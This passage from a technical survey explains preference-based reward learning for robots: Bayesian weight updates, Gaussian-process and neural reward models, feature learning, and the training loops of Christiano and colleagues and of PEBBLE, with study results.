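The second update starts from these new probabilities. Suppose the next pair has a feature difference of (−1, 1), and the person picks the slower clip, which keeps more distance. The probabilities become 0.31, 0.43 and 0.26. The person has now chosen speed once and distance once, so the candidate that puts weight on both is the most probable.

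### Why the program draws samples

Real weights can take any value, not just three. To fix the otherwise arbitrary scale of the reward, Sadigh and colleagues limited the weight vector to a length of at most 1. They initially treated every point in this ball as equally likely. Multiplying the probabilities of all the answers so far, given a particular set of weights, easily gives the probability of those weights up to a constant. But finding the constant or the average weights requires adding up over the whole ball. A grid with 100 values per weight has 10,000 points for two features and ten billion for five.

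The program instead draws a sample of weight vectors with the Metropolis algorithm. It starts at one point and proposes a small random step. If the new point is more probable, the program moves there. If the new point is a third as probable, the program moves there one time in three and otherwise stays put. Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so the unknown constant cancels out. After many steps, the program has spent time in each region in proportion to that region's probability. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) used 1,000 such samples in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. The method works well here because the distribution has a single peak, so the program can't get stuck on a lower one.

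To speed up sampling, both projects replaced the Bradley–Terry probability with a simpler function, which is $\min(1, e^{w \cdot \psi})$ when the person picks A. Before normalization, this function leaves the probability of weight vectors that agree with the answer unchanged and lowers only the others. In the three-candidate example it would give 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so it doesn't distinguish a candidate that strongly favours A from one that barely does.

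To make the car drive, the program averages the samples and searches for the trajectory that scores highest under the average weights.

### How many answers it takes

In simulations, researchers can choose the true weights, have a program answer according to them, and measure how close the learned weights come. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors, which averages 0 at the start and reaches 1 when they point the same way. In Sadigh's driving simulation with five features, the learned weights were close to the true ones after 200 answers. However, the cosine reflects driving quality imperfectly, because different weights can lead to the same best trajectory.

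In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) ran larger tests with 100 sets of true weights for each task. They used 60 error-free answers per run on most tasks, and 90 on the moon landing task, which has six features and was harder to learn. The clips came from random actions, so few showed good behaviour. Bıyık and colleagues explain that this doesn't matter as long as the clips cover the range of feature values. Under a linear reward, a person trades speed against distance at the same rate in bad driving as in good driving, so the program can learn the rate from either. If people's trade-offs change as the driving gets better, poor clips will give the wrong weights.

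Studies with people suggest similar numbers. Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people each answer 150 queries about driving and another 150 about a robot that tosses an object towards two baskets. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tossing. They judged this by watching the resulting behaviour, since nobody knew the participants' true weights. In the driving test, they fixed the car's speed and let the program choose only the steering, which made the task easier.

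Sadigh asked each participant for only ten answers, but started from weights that were already reasonable. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate driving based on their learned weights and on altered versions of those weights. They tended to prefer the learned version. But most ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can adapt to individuals. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the limited features and simulator, though the shared starting point probably contributed too. Ten two-way answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, which leaves little room to correct five weights.

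The 150-answer study provides better evidence of individual differences. The driving weights were again similar, but the researchers had told everyone to aim for safe and efficient driving. In the tossing task, participants could choose their own target, and their weights fell into four groups. Some preferred the far basket but accepted the near one. Three people wanted the near basket. Others wanted the far basket and preferred overshooting to landing in the near one, because they saw an overshoot as at least an attempt at the far basket. A fourth group resembled the first, but the learned weights were less certain because these participants didn't know how to compare throws that landed between the baskets.

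Researchers can also inspect the weights to catch problems before the robot acts on what it has learned. For example, two drivers' weights on avoiding collisions differed from everyone else's. One driver preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses. To interpret the weights, researchers need to know how the designer defined and scaled each feature. In Sadigh's simulation, for instance, staying on the road had a negative weight and staying in the lane a positive one, although both encourage careful driving.

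Named features also allow other kinds of questions. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), people answered questions about the features as well as choosing which clip they preferred, and the program used both answers as evidence about the weights. In simulations this was faster than using comparisons alone, and in a laboratory study of driving styles it learned rewards closer to what the participants wanted.

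### Starting from demonstrations

The program doesn't have to begin by treating all weights as equally likely. If a person can demonstrate the task, even roughly, the demonstration can narrow down the weights before the first query. APReL supports this with a method that Palan and colleagues introduced in 2019. They assume that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories that score well under their own weights. The starting probability of each candidate is then

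$$p_0(w) \propto p(w)\, \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i} w \cdot \Phi(\xi_i)\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the demonstrations $\xi_i$, and $\beta$ is the designer's estimate of how skilled the demonstrator is. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrations have no effect.

Suppose the person in the earlier example first demonstrates a drive with feature totals of (1, 2). With $\beta = 1$, the three candidates start with probabilities of 0.14, 0.47 and 0.39 instead of a third each. If the person then picks clip A, the probabilities become 0.24, 0.55 and 0.20. The middle candidate is ahead after one answer, whereas without the demonstration it needed two answers to take the lead.

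The formula uses only the totals of the demonstrated drive and ignores what else the person could have done. If every possible drive on that road scored high on distance, we would learn little about the person's wishes from a high score, but the program would still increase the weight on distance. Palan and colleagues also cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they do themselves, so demonstrations can mislead in this way too.

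Later comparisons can correct such errors. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) proved that it is most efficient to collect demonstrations first and ask questions afterwards. Because the program can't steer the demonstrations, asking questions last lets it choose ones about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

Palan and colleagues tried the combination with 15 people and a real seven-jointed robot arm. Each person spent about 30 minutes training the arm to reach for a target. Participants rated the arm's behavior as closer to what they wanted than its behavior under a reward learned only from demonstrations. Some complained about the wait while the program computed each new pair of trajectories.

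### Gaussian-process rewards

A linear reward can't express every preference, even when the features include everything the person cares about. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh et al., 2020) illustrated this with a robot arm playing a version of mini-golf. The two features were the speed and angle of the shot, which were all the robot could vary. A linear reward always rises or always falls as one of these increases, unless that feature's weight is zero. The best shot is therefore at the limits of what the robot can do, so a linear reward can't represent a preference for a target in the middle.

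They replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Instead of assuming a particular formula for the reward, it assumes that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. For two trajectories with features $x$ and $x'$, the basic measure of similarity is

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\theta \lVert x - x' \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\lVert x - x' \rVert$ is the distance between them and the designer chooses $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, two shots at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.78, so learning about one reveals a lot about the other. At a distance of 2, the similarity is only 0.02. To settle the free constant, the researchers also fixed the reward at zero for one arbitrary point.

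After each answer, the program looks for the reward values that best explain all the choices so far while staying similar for similar trajectories. The exact distribution of these values has no convenient formula, so the program approximates it with a bell curve centered on this solution. This gives an expected reward and a margin of uncertainty for any trajectory. The uncertainty is small near trajectories the person has compared and large elsewhere, so the program can use it to choose the next question.

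Ten people took part in the mini-golf study. Each assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets, whose positions the robot wasn't given, and answered 15 queries for each of three methods. Five more queries tested how well the learned rewards predicted their choices. Participants also rated the best shot under each reward from 1 to 9.

| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
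| Gaussian process, chosen queries | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen queries | 62% | 3.4 |

The predictions differ by only six answers out of 50, but the ratings differ much more. The linear reward predicted choices as well as the Gaussian process with random queries, yet its best shots were worse. It did well only when a person's favourite target was near the edge.

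The linear reward did poorly partly because of the choice of features. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that it could handle the task if its features included the distance to each target, but the designer would then need to know where the targets were. In simulated driving and tossing, the linear reward learned faster when the true reward was linear, although the Gaussian process caught up. When the true reward included squares and products of the features, the Gaussian process did better, and the linear reward's accuracy varied widely between runs.

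A longer version of this work, *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), states that neural reward models typically need tens of thousands of answers. That estimate seems too high for some tasks, such as the simulated backflip, but 15 answers is still far fewer than the backflip needed.

This saving depends on having a short list of features. As the list grows, the calculations for a Gaussian process become slow and each comparison covers a smaller part of the range of possible trajectories. Designers therefore still have to decide in advance which features might matter. If a passenger dislikes sudden braking and no feature measures it, the program will fit the passenger's choices using speed or distance, and further answers may only narrow its estimate around the wrong reward.

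## Choosing and learning the features a reward depends on

A reward function can score two clips differently only if they differ in at least one of its inputs. If the only inputs are a car's speed and its distance from other cars, a smooth drive and a jerky one that match on both get the same score. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that this limit holds however the reward combines its features, whether through a weighted sum or a neural network.

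### How a missing feature distorts the other weights

Suppose a passenger likes speed but strongly dislikes hard braking, so that their true reward is

$$R = \text{speed} - 2 \times \text{braking}$$

Suppose the designer has provided only a speed feature, but the passenger's reward rises by 1 for each unit of speed and falls by 2 for each unit of braking. In every query, the car in one clip is one unit faster than the car in the other. In heavy traffic, the faster car also brakes one unit more, so the difference in reward is 1 − 2 = −1, and under the Bradley–Terry model the passenger picks the faster car 27% of the time. On an open road, neither car brakes, so the difference is 1 and the passenger picks the faster car 73% of the time.

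The program fits a single weight on speed to all the answers together. With plenty of answers, that weight depends on where the clips came from:

| Pairs filmed in traffic | Faster clip chosen | Fitted weight on speed | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | +1.00 | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 75% | 38% | −0.47 | 62% |
| 100% | 27% | −1.00 | 73% |

The passenger's own weight on speed is +1 in every row. With a braking feature and clips from both kinds of road, the program would recover weights of +1 on speed and −2 on braking, and predict 73% of choices.

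If all the clips come from traffic, the fitted reward penalises speed, and a car trained on it would drive slowly even on an empty road. This mistake can't be detected from the clips, because in traffic the wrong reward predicts the labeller's choices as well as the true one. If the clips include both busy and empty roads, the fitted reward predicts choices less accurately, but an inconsistent labeller would cause the same drop in accuracy.

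### Defining the features

Including every available quantity as a feature is risky. Each extra feature increases the number of answers needed to learn the reward, and the reward model may put weight on irrelevant features that happen to correlate with people's choices, as Tien and colleagues showed with distractor features.

The designer also fixes the shape of each feature. In a driving simulation used by Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, the collision feature is

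$$-\exp\left[-\left(7(x_r - x_h)^2 + 3(y_r - y_h)^2\right)\right]$$

where $x$ is the position across the road, $y$ is the position along it, and the subscripts mark the robot's car and the human-driven one. If the cars are in exactly the same place, the feature is −1. Lane centres are 0.17 apart, so driving side by side in neighbouring lanes gives −0.82. Whatever weight the program learns, this feature makes a moment of driving alongside another car cost 82% as much as a moment of crashing into it.

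Squaring the distances also removes their sign, so being ahead of the other car counts the same as being behind it. This works for avoiding collisions, but the feature can't express a preference for overtaking. Katz and colleagues allowed only weights of zero or more, so a higher feature value always had to mean better driving. The lane-keeping formula printed in their paper breaks this rule, because its value is lowest at the centre of a lane. This is probably a misprint, but if the program contained the same mistake, no number of answers could have corrected it.

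The scale of a feature matters because many methods limit the length of the weight vector to 1. Suppose two clips differ by 5 metres in their distance from a pedestrian. If the feature is measured in kilometres, the difference is 0.005, and even with the largest allowed weight, the model predicts that a person will choose the safer clip only 50.1% of the time. Katz and colleagues therefore scaled their features so that the average over a clip stayed between −1 and 1.

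A feature summed over time can have a good total despite a brief, serious failure. A car that stays 3 metres from a cyclist for ten steps has a total distance of 30. A car that stays 3.5 metres away for nine steps and hits the cyclist on the tenth has a total of 31.5, so a reward based on total distance is higher for the car that crashes. The smallest distance during the clip ranks the two correctly, but the designer can calculate it only once the clip is over. A penalty that rises steeply at close range is a compromise that the designer can still calculate at each step.

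Labellers must also be able to see what a feature measures, which is why Christiano and colleagues dropped torque penalties. A reward model that receives torques as input may still give them weight if they correlate with something labellers can see.

### Adding a neural feature to hand-coded ones

Katz and colleagues kept four hand-coded features, for lane-keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance, and trained a small neural network to supply a fifth. The network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car.

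Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries, which the program chose using the hand-coded features alone. The program first estimated the four weights from these answers. It then trained the network and all the weights together on 70 of the answers, with the usual cross-entropy loss. The researchers repeated this training 40 times per driver and kept the five networks that best predicted the remaining 30 answers. For the final test, every driver answered the same 75 new queries.

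Adding the fifth feature improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The best trajectories looked the same for almost all drivers with the hand-coded features alone, but varied once the fifth was added. All but one of the new trajectories stayed on the road and avoided collisions. The exception was for the driver whose predictions had not improved. The hand-coded features had already predicted that driver's choices best, so adding an unnecessary feature can do harm. The test clips were optimal under various hand-coded weights, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of driving.

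Katz and colleagues interpreted the network by varying one or two inputs and holding the others fixed. For one driver, the feature peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and fell quickly as the heading turned to either side. A map of the feature by car position showed low values near the other car and off the road, and the highest values just to the left of that car. They read this as a preference for keeping up with traffic.

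The map was the same in front of the other car as behind it because the network received only an unsigned distance. The researchers then added an input that was positive when the gap along the road was growing and negative when it was shrinking. The new map showed that this driver preferred to be in front. The effect of the extra input varied between drivers.

### Asking people about the features

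Choosing between two whole drives teaches a feature only indirectly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had people teach the missing feature by itself. When someone pushes a robot arm off its path, perhaps because it is carrying coffee over a laptop, the program estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the program prompts the person for feature traces, in which the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is high, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is low.

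Every state in a trace should have a higher feature value than the states after it. The traces averaged 39 states, and a trace of that length gives 741 ordered pairs, so ten give 7,410. The program also treats the starting points of different traces as ties, and their end points as ties. It fits a neural network to all these pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, using feature values in place of total rewards. It then uses the original push to set the new feature's weight.

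An expert taught most of the six features well with ten traces each, and the resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those learned from the same number of demonstrations. But the network performed poorly when given both object positions and the gripper's rotation, so the researchers gave it only the kind of input each feature needed. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, and their results were much closer to the expert's than to an untrained network's. The researchers had told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people might not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. The program may also never request traces if an existing feature happens to explain the push.

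People can reveal that a feature matters without naming it. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three trajectories and asked which two were most similar. A network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and training moves the lists for the similar pair closer together and the third list further away. The numbers then serve as features for learning anyone's preferences.

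On a simulated robot arm, training the network on 100 similarity answers did not improve it, but training on 1,000 clearly did. Ten people then gave 100 answers each. The network trained on their pooled answers captured the relevant distances about twice as well as an untrained one. It also helped predict the choices of people whose similarity answers were left out of its training. The gain in predicting choices was smaller than in simulation. Some participants found it hard to judge three-dimensional movement on a screen. The researchers had also explained the two relevant features to participants beforehand.

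A more direct approach is to ask people why they made a choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, which one was better on each feature, and which features mattered. Their program assumes that the features a person didn't mention were irrelevant. It creates new training examples by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same answer. With four unmentioned features, one answer yields up to 15 extra examples.

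In a study with 36 people, this method produced more accurate rewards than choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered. People who answered questions about every feature found the task harder and more frustrating than people who only made choices. People who made choices and described the important features did not report significantly more difficulty than those who only made choices, but with 12 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the descriptions take no extra effort. The swaps can also introduce errors. If the passenger in the braking example mentions only speed when explaining a choice, the program will create examples in which braking makes no difference.

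### Using reasons to train a reward model

People can also give reasons for their preferences in ordinary language. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot choosing a box to store toys in. In every training query, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the reward model can't distinguish a preference about size from one about colour. The reason "because it picks up the large box" identifies size as the feature that matters to the person.

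Hwang and colleagues' program uses a language model to turn the reason for a choice into a vector, then splits its representation of each clip into a part parallel to this vector and a part perpendicular to it. Training makes the parallel part account for the choice and limits how much the perpendicular part can contribute. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the link between size and colour changed, and up to twice the policy performance on new tasks.

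Asking people for the reasons behind their choices doesn't always add much. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human choices about a simulated off-road vehicle, tagged with reasons such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". They trained a network to predict both the choices and the tags. They also tested a penalty on rewards that were large or changed abruptly from one step to the next. They then trained the policy on a mixture of the learned reward and an ordinary task reward. The table shows the results when the learned reward had the larger of two weights in this mixture.

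| Reward model trained on | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by blinded judges |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Choices, with the penalty | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 73% | 80% |

Using reasons as well as choices worked better than using choices alone, but the penalty worked at least as well and required nothing from the labellers. Reasons may have helped no more than the penalty because a model can learn to predict a tag without its reward depending on what the tag describes.

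### Features and reward code from language models

A language model can suggest which features are relevant from a description of the task. In *Masked IRL* (2025), the language model identifies the parts of the robot's state that don't matter for an instruction, and training discourages the reward from depending on them. Giving the reward model the instruction without this masking was not enough, because the reward model could still fit accidental patterns. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken corrections to specify the features and demonstrations to set their weights.

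Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use comparisons to learn what demonstrations leave out. Someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep it away from the laptop but forget about the people nearby. The program looks for features that were handled inconsistently in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies which of these are irrelevant. The program then keeps the weights learned for the well-taught features, relearns those for the neglected features from scratch, and holds those for the irrelevant features near zero. In simulations, this raised the quality of the robot's behaviour by 13.0% after five queries, compared with starting from the demonstrations without these adjustments.

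In a study with 12 people, telling participants which feature the robot was unsure about improved the learned rewards further. The researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the program could find them. But in simulations with one neglected feature, directing attention to it led performance to peak early and then decline, because answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study also said they weren't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

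Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, use language models to write the features. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss the task and the available measurements, write a few features as Python functions, and estimate the range of each feature's total over an episode. The program draws hypothetical totals from these ranges and collects comparisons between them, for example between few critical Covid cases under a strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. With a linear reward, an episode's return depends only on the weights and these totals, so the comparisons can determine the weights without a simulation.

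The researchers measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. In a task of giving insulin with minimal health risk, a reward written entirely by a language model from a realistic description scored 0.27. When a language model used the same description to answer comparisons, the reward learned from its answers scored 0.85. With a much more detailed description, the written reward scored 0.21 and the one learned from comparisons scored 0.84. With the realistic description, comparisons did worse than direct writing on one of the two traffic-control rewards.

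In another test, the answers came from the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues labeled imaginary totals using a substitute for that reward, which they fitted to the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring. This probably made the test easier. The researchers didn't train policies on the learned rewards or have people answer queries in any of these experiments. People may find it hard to compare outcomes that could never happen.

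Earlier systems had people judge the behaviour that each piece of reward code produced. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes several reward functions, the program trains a policy on each, and people rank videos of the results. The language model then writes new functions based on the best and worst ones. *REvolve* (2024) also improves reward code over several generations, with ten people each judging 20 pairs of videos per generation. These systems can add a missing feature in any round, but every round requires training several new policies.

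### Comparing the options

The studies used different tasks, so the amounts of human input in the table are only a rough guide.

| Method | Human input | Readability | How it can miss something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded features | About 70 to 150 choices per person | High, if the definitions are clear | The designer forgets a feature |
| An added neural feature | 100 choices per person | Partial, through plots | The network lacks the right input |
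| Feature traces | 10 traces per feature, plus corrections | Named features, but neural functions | Nobody notices or can demonstrate it |
| Similarity judgements | 1,000 pooled answers, plus choices | Low, since the features have no names | The trajectories don't show it clearly |
| Choices with reasons | 30 answers per person for mushrooms, 350 in total for driving | Depends on the reward model | People don't mention it |
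| Features written by a language model | No human answers tested in the 2026 study | High, as short code | The model doesn't propose it |

Hand-coded features work well when designers can list the relevant quantities and vary them independently in the clips. If they can't, feature traces require the least human input to learn a single physical quantity that someone can identify. A list of features from a language model is easy to produce and check, but it can include only what the robot measures.

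Designers can also skip choosing features and give a neural network the robot's whole state. They then can't leave out a quantity that the sensors record, but the clips still have to show it varying independently of the quantities that usually change with it.

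## Training a neural reward model and a policy together

Christiano and colleagues gave their neural reward model the robot's full observations and actions, and kept refitting it while the robot learned. They trained the policy on the reward model's scores and used clips of the policy's behavior to refit the reward model.

### How the loop runs

At the start, the policy is a network with random weights and the robot flails about. Labellers make a quarter of their comparisons on clips of this behaviour, or 175 out of 700. After that, the program asks for answers at a rate proportional to

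$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps the robot has practised. The rate falls to half after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. The early answers give the policy a usable reward to start from, and the later ones cover behaviour that the robot couldn't produce at first.

Each clip lasts 1.5 seconds, or between 15 and 60 steps depending on the robot. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and shows people the ones on which its reward networks' predictions differ most. People took three to five seconds per answer, so 700 comparisons took between 35 minutes and an hour.

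The reward model is an ensemble of three small networks, each with two layers of 64 units. Each network trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. For each network, the program also holds out about 37% of the answers, the share that such a draw misses on average. The program adjusts a penalty on large network weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. It strengthens the penalty if the held-out loss is much higher than the training loss, which means the network is memorising individual choices, and relaxes it if the two losses are almost equal.

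The program then rescales each of the three networks' outputs and averages them, and the policy trains on this average. The rescaling is needed because comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward. One network's scores might range from −10 to 10 and another's from −1 to 1, and a plain average would mostly follow the first.

### Why the reward keeps changing

Suppose the first clips show the Hopper either toppling backwards or lurching forwards before falling. Labellers prefer the lurch, and the reward model learns to give high scores for leaning forward. The policy then learns to dive. The next clips include dives and a few clumsy hops, and labellers prefer the hops. After refitting, the reward model gives a lower score to the dive, which the policy has just been trained to do over thousands of steps.

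The reward model was right about the first clips, but its training data included no human answers about diving or hopping because the robot hadn't yet done either. Every improvement in the policy can take the robot into states that the existing answers don't cover, so people have to keep judging new clips as the policy trains.

A learning algorithm in this loop has to cope with a changing reward, since an action that scored well earlier may score badly later. TRPO is on-policy, so it never learns from outdated scores, but it also has to keep trying alternatives. A policy that has settled on one behaviour produces little experience of any other, so it has nothing better to switch to if the reward changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted TRPO's bonus for varied actions, the only setting they changed from values that worked well with ordinary rewards.

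### Eight simulated robots

They tested the loop on eight tasks in the MuJoCo simulator: running with the Hopper, Walker, Half-Cheetah and Ant, swimming, reaching for a dot with an arm, and balancing a single or double pendulum. They removed the benchmark's torque penalties and early endings so that the robot had to learn the task from the comparisons alone. One version of the loop learned from 700 human answers. Others learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a scripted teacher that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. For comparison, they trained TRPO directly on the true reward.

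With 700 answers, the loop nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, though its results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 scripted answers, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. This is plausible, since each answer covers 1.5 seconds and the network only has to get the total for the clip right, so it can assign part of the credit for a long stride to the push-off.

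Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, except on the Ant, where they did clearly better. The instructions told labellers to judge first whether the robot was upright and only then how fast it moved. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The advantage of human answers on the Ant is therefore partly due to the instructions, which described the task better than the benchmark's reward did.

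The human results are less certain than the scripted ones. Each human curve comes from a single run, while the others average five. One of the researchers labelled the Half-Cheetah and the reaching arm because time was short, and contractors labelled the rest. The Hopper's progress was irregular because one contractor didn't keep to the labelling schedule. All eight true rewards were also simple functions of the robot's observations, with no terms more complicated than squares and products, so learning them didn't really require a neural network.

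The backflip is a better test of what the network can learn. After the 900 queries, the Hopper could flip, land upright and flip again. The Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, which the researchers also answered in under an hour. The researchers judged both results by eye.

### Removing parts of the method

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the loop mattered by removing them one at a time and training on 700 scripted answers, with five runs per task.

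In one version, the program collected all its human feedback at the start of training. The policy did badly, and sometimes behaved bizarrely, because the reward model had captured only part of the true reward and the policy maximised that part. The clearest example comes from the same test on Atari games, where a program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

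Showing people single frames instead of clips also made the results much worse for the same number of answers. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clips, and beyond a certain point their answering time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to pick the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun.

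In a third version, the scripted teacher reported each clip's exact total reward, and the network learned to predict it by minimising squared error. An exact total gives the network far more information than a choice between two clips, yet this version worked much worse on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to the varying scale of the rewards. If a clip from early in training has a total of 20 and a later one has a total of 200, a 10% error produces a squared error of 4 on the first and 400 on the second, so clips with large totals have more influence on training. When the network learns from comparisons instead, a pair of clumsy attempts counts as much as a pair of good ones.

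This test says little about people, who don't report exact totals, and newer methods avoid the problem of scale by using only the order of the scores. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, have people rate one stretch of behaviour at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. Their program, R4, takes one example from each category, ranks the three by predicted return, and compares these ranks with the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

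$$\frac{(0-1)^2 + (2-2)^2 + (1-0)^2}{3} = 0.67$$

The calculation uses smoothed ranks so that small changes in the reward can reduce the loss. It never compares two examples with the same rating, and it doesn't require a value for how much better "good" is than "neutral".

With simulated ratings on several locomotion tasks, R4 matched or beat methods that learn from comparisons. In a study with human ratings on two tasks, it beat an older rating method, and participants reported little mental effort. So the poor result for scores in 2017 came from how the network used them and doesn't show that rating clips is a bad idea. These results don't show whether people's ratings train better policies than the same people's comparisons.

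### PEBBLE

Christiano and colleagues thought there was little to gain from reducing the number of human answers further. For an Atari game, they estimated about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. But training a robot in fewer steps also takes less of the time of the person giving feedback, and TRPO needs a great many steps.

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic, which learns from stored steps whose rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. Suppose the reward model gives the robot 0.8 for diving forward, then gives a later dive −0.4 after training on new answers from the labellers. If both rewards stay in memory unchanged, the critic learns that a dive is worth about 0.2, which matches neither the labellers' current view nor the reward model's earlier score.

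PEBBLE therefore rescores every stored step each time the reward model changes, so both dives get a reward of −0.4. The physics hasn't changed, so the record of where each action led is still correct, and only the reward needs replacing. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) consider the computation needed for this rescoring to be the method's main limitation.

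PEBBLE also changes what happens before the first question. A robot with a random policy mostly twitches, and people learn little from comparing one twitch with another. So for the first 10,000 steps, about ten episodes, the robot explores without any labels. Its reward in this phase is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ among all those the robot has visited. In a state at a distance of 2 from that neighbour, the robot earns 0.69. At a distance of 0.1 it earns −2.30. As the robot fills in one region, the reward there falls and the policy moves on to unfamiliar positions. The first clips then show a wider range of movement, and the exploratory steps stay in memory for later training with the learned reward.

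After this phase, the program alternates between asking questions and practicing the task. On the Walker and the Half-Cheetah, with a budget of 1,400 answers, it asked 140 questions every 20,000 steps. On the Quadruped, it asked 70 at a time.

Lee and colleagues used a scripted teacher and ran each experiment ten times. On all three robots, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers from the teacher reached the same score as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also reimplemented the method of Christiano and colleagues, replacing TRPO with PPO. Even with 2,100 answers, this version scored lower than PPO trained on the true reward. Comparing each method with its own algorithm trained on the true reward is fairer than comparing the two methods directly, because soft actor-critic learns faster than PPO with any reward.

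On the Quadruped, rescoring the stored steps improved the results considerably, and exploring first improved them further. Adding the exploration phase to the PPO version also improved its results on the Quadruped and the Walker, so the phase can help without an off-policy algorithm. The reward model again learned more from clips than from single steps.

Handling objects took far more answers. PEBBLE matched training on the true reward on six Meta-World tasks, but it used 2,500 to 10,000 answers for tasks such as closing a drawer or opening a window, 25,000 for opening a drawer, and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000. A scripted teacher can answer instantly and without mistakes, but Abdelkareem and colleagues note that PEBBLE did much worse in a later benchmark when the scripted teacher made errors.

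Lee and colleagues also taught some behaviours using their own answers. They used 50 answers to teach a cart to swing a pole, 200 to teach the Quadruped to wave a chosen front leg, and 50 to teach the Hopper to do a backflip. The earlier backflip took 900, but nobody measured the quality of either flip, so the real saving could be smaller or larger than the difference between the two counts.

In the Walker task, human answers corrected a flaw in the benchmark's reward. The agent trained on that reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg, but with 200 human answers it learned to walk on both. A scripted teacher could not have taught this, because it would have given the one-legged walk a perfect score.

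### Getting more from each answer

Most later methods keep PEBBLE's loop and try to reduce the number of answers it needs. SURF (2022), as Abdelkareem and colleagues describe it, applies the reward model to pairs that nobody has judged. If the model is confident enough that one clip would win, SURF adds the prediction to the training data as a pseudo-label. SURF also makes extra examples by randomly trimming labelled clips and keeping the original answer. If the reward model is confident but wrong, pseudo-labelling trains it on its own mistake, and trimming may remove the event, such as a fall, that decided the labeller's choice.

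Pseudo-labels are safer if they come from somewhere else. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use a model that turns images and sentences into comparable lists of numbers. The more closely each frame of a clip matches a description such as "open the door", the higher the clip scores, and the program prefers the clip with the higher total. These labels are cheap but unreliable. The program therefore checks how much probability the reward model gives to each one:

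- If the reward model roughly agrees with the label, the program keeps it.
- If the reward model gives the label almost no chance, the program reverses it.
- If the disagreement is in between, the pair can go to a more reliable labeller, who may be a person or a larger AI model.

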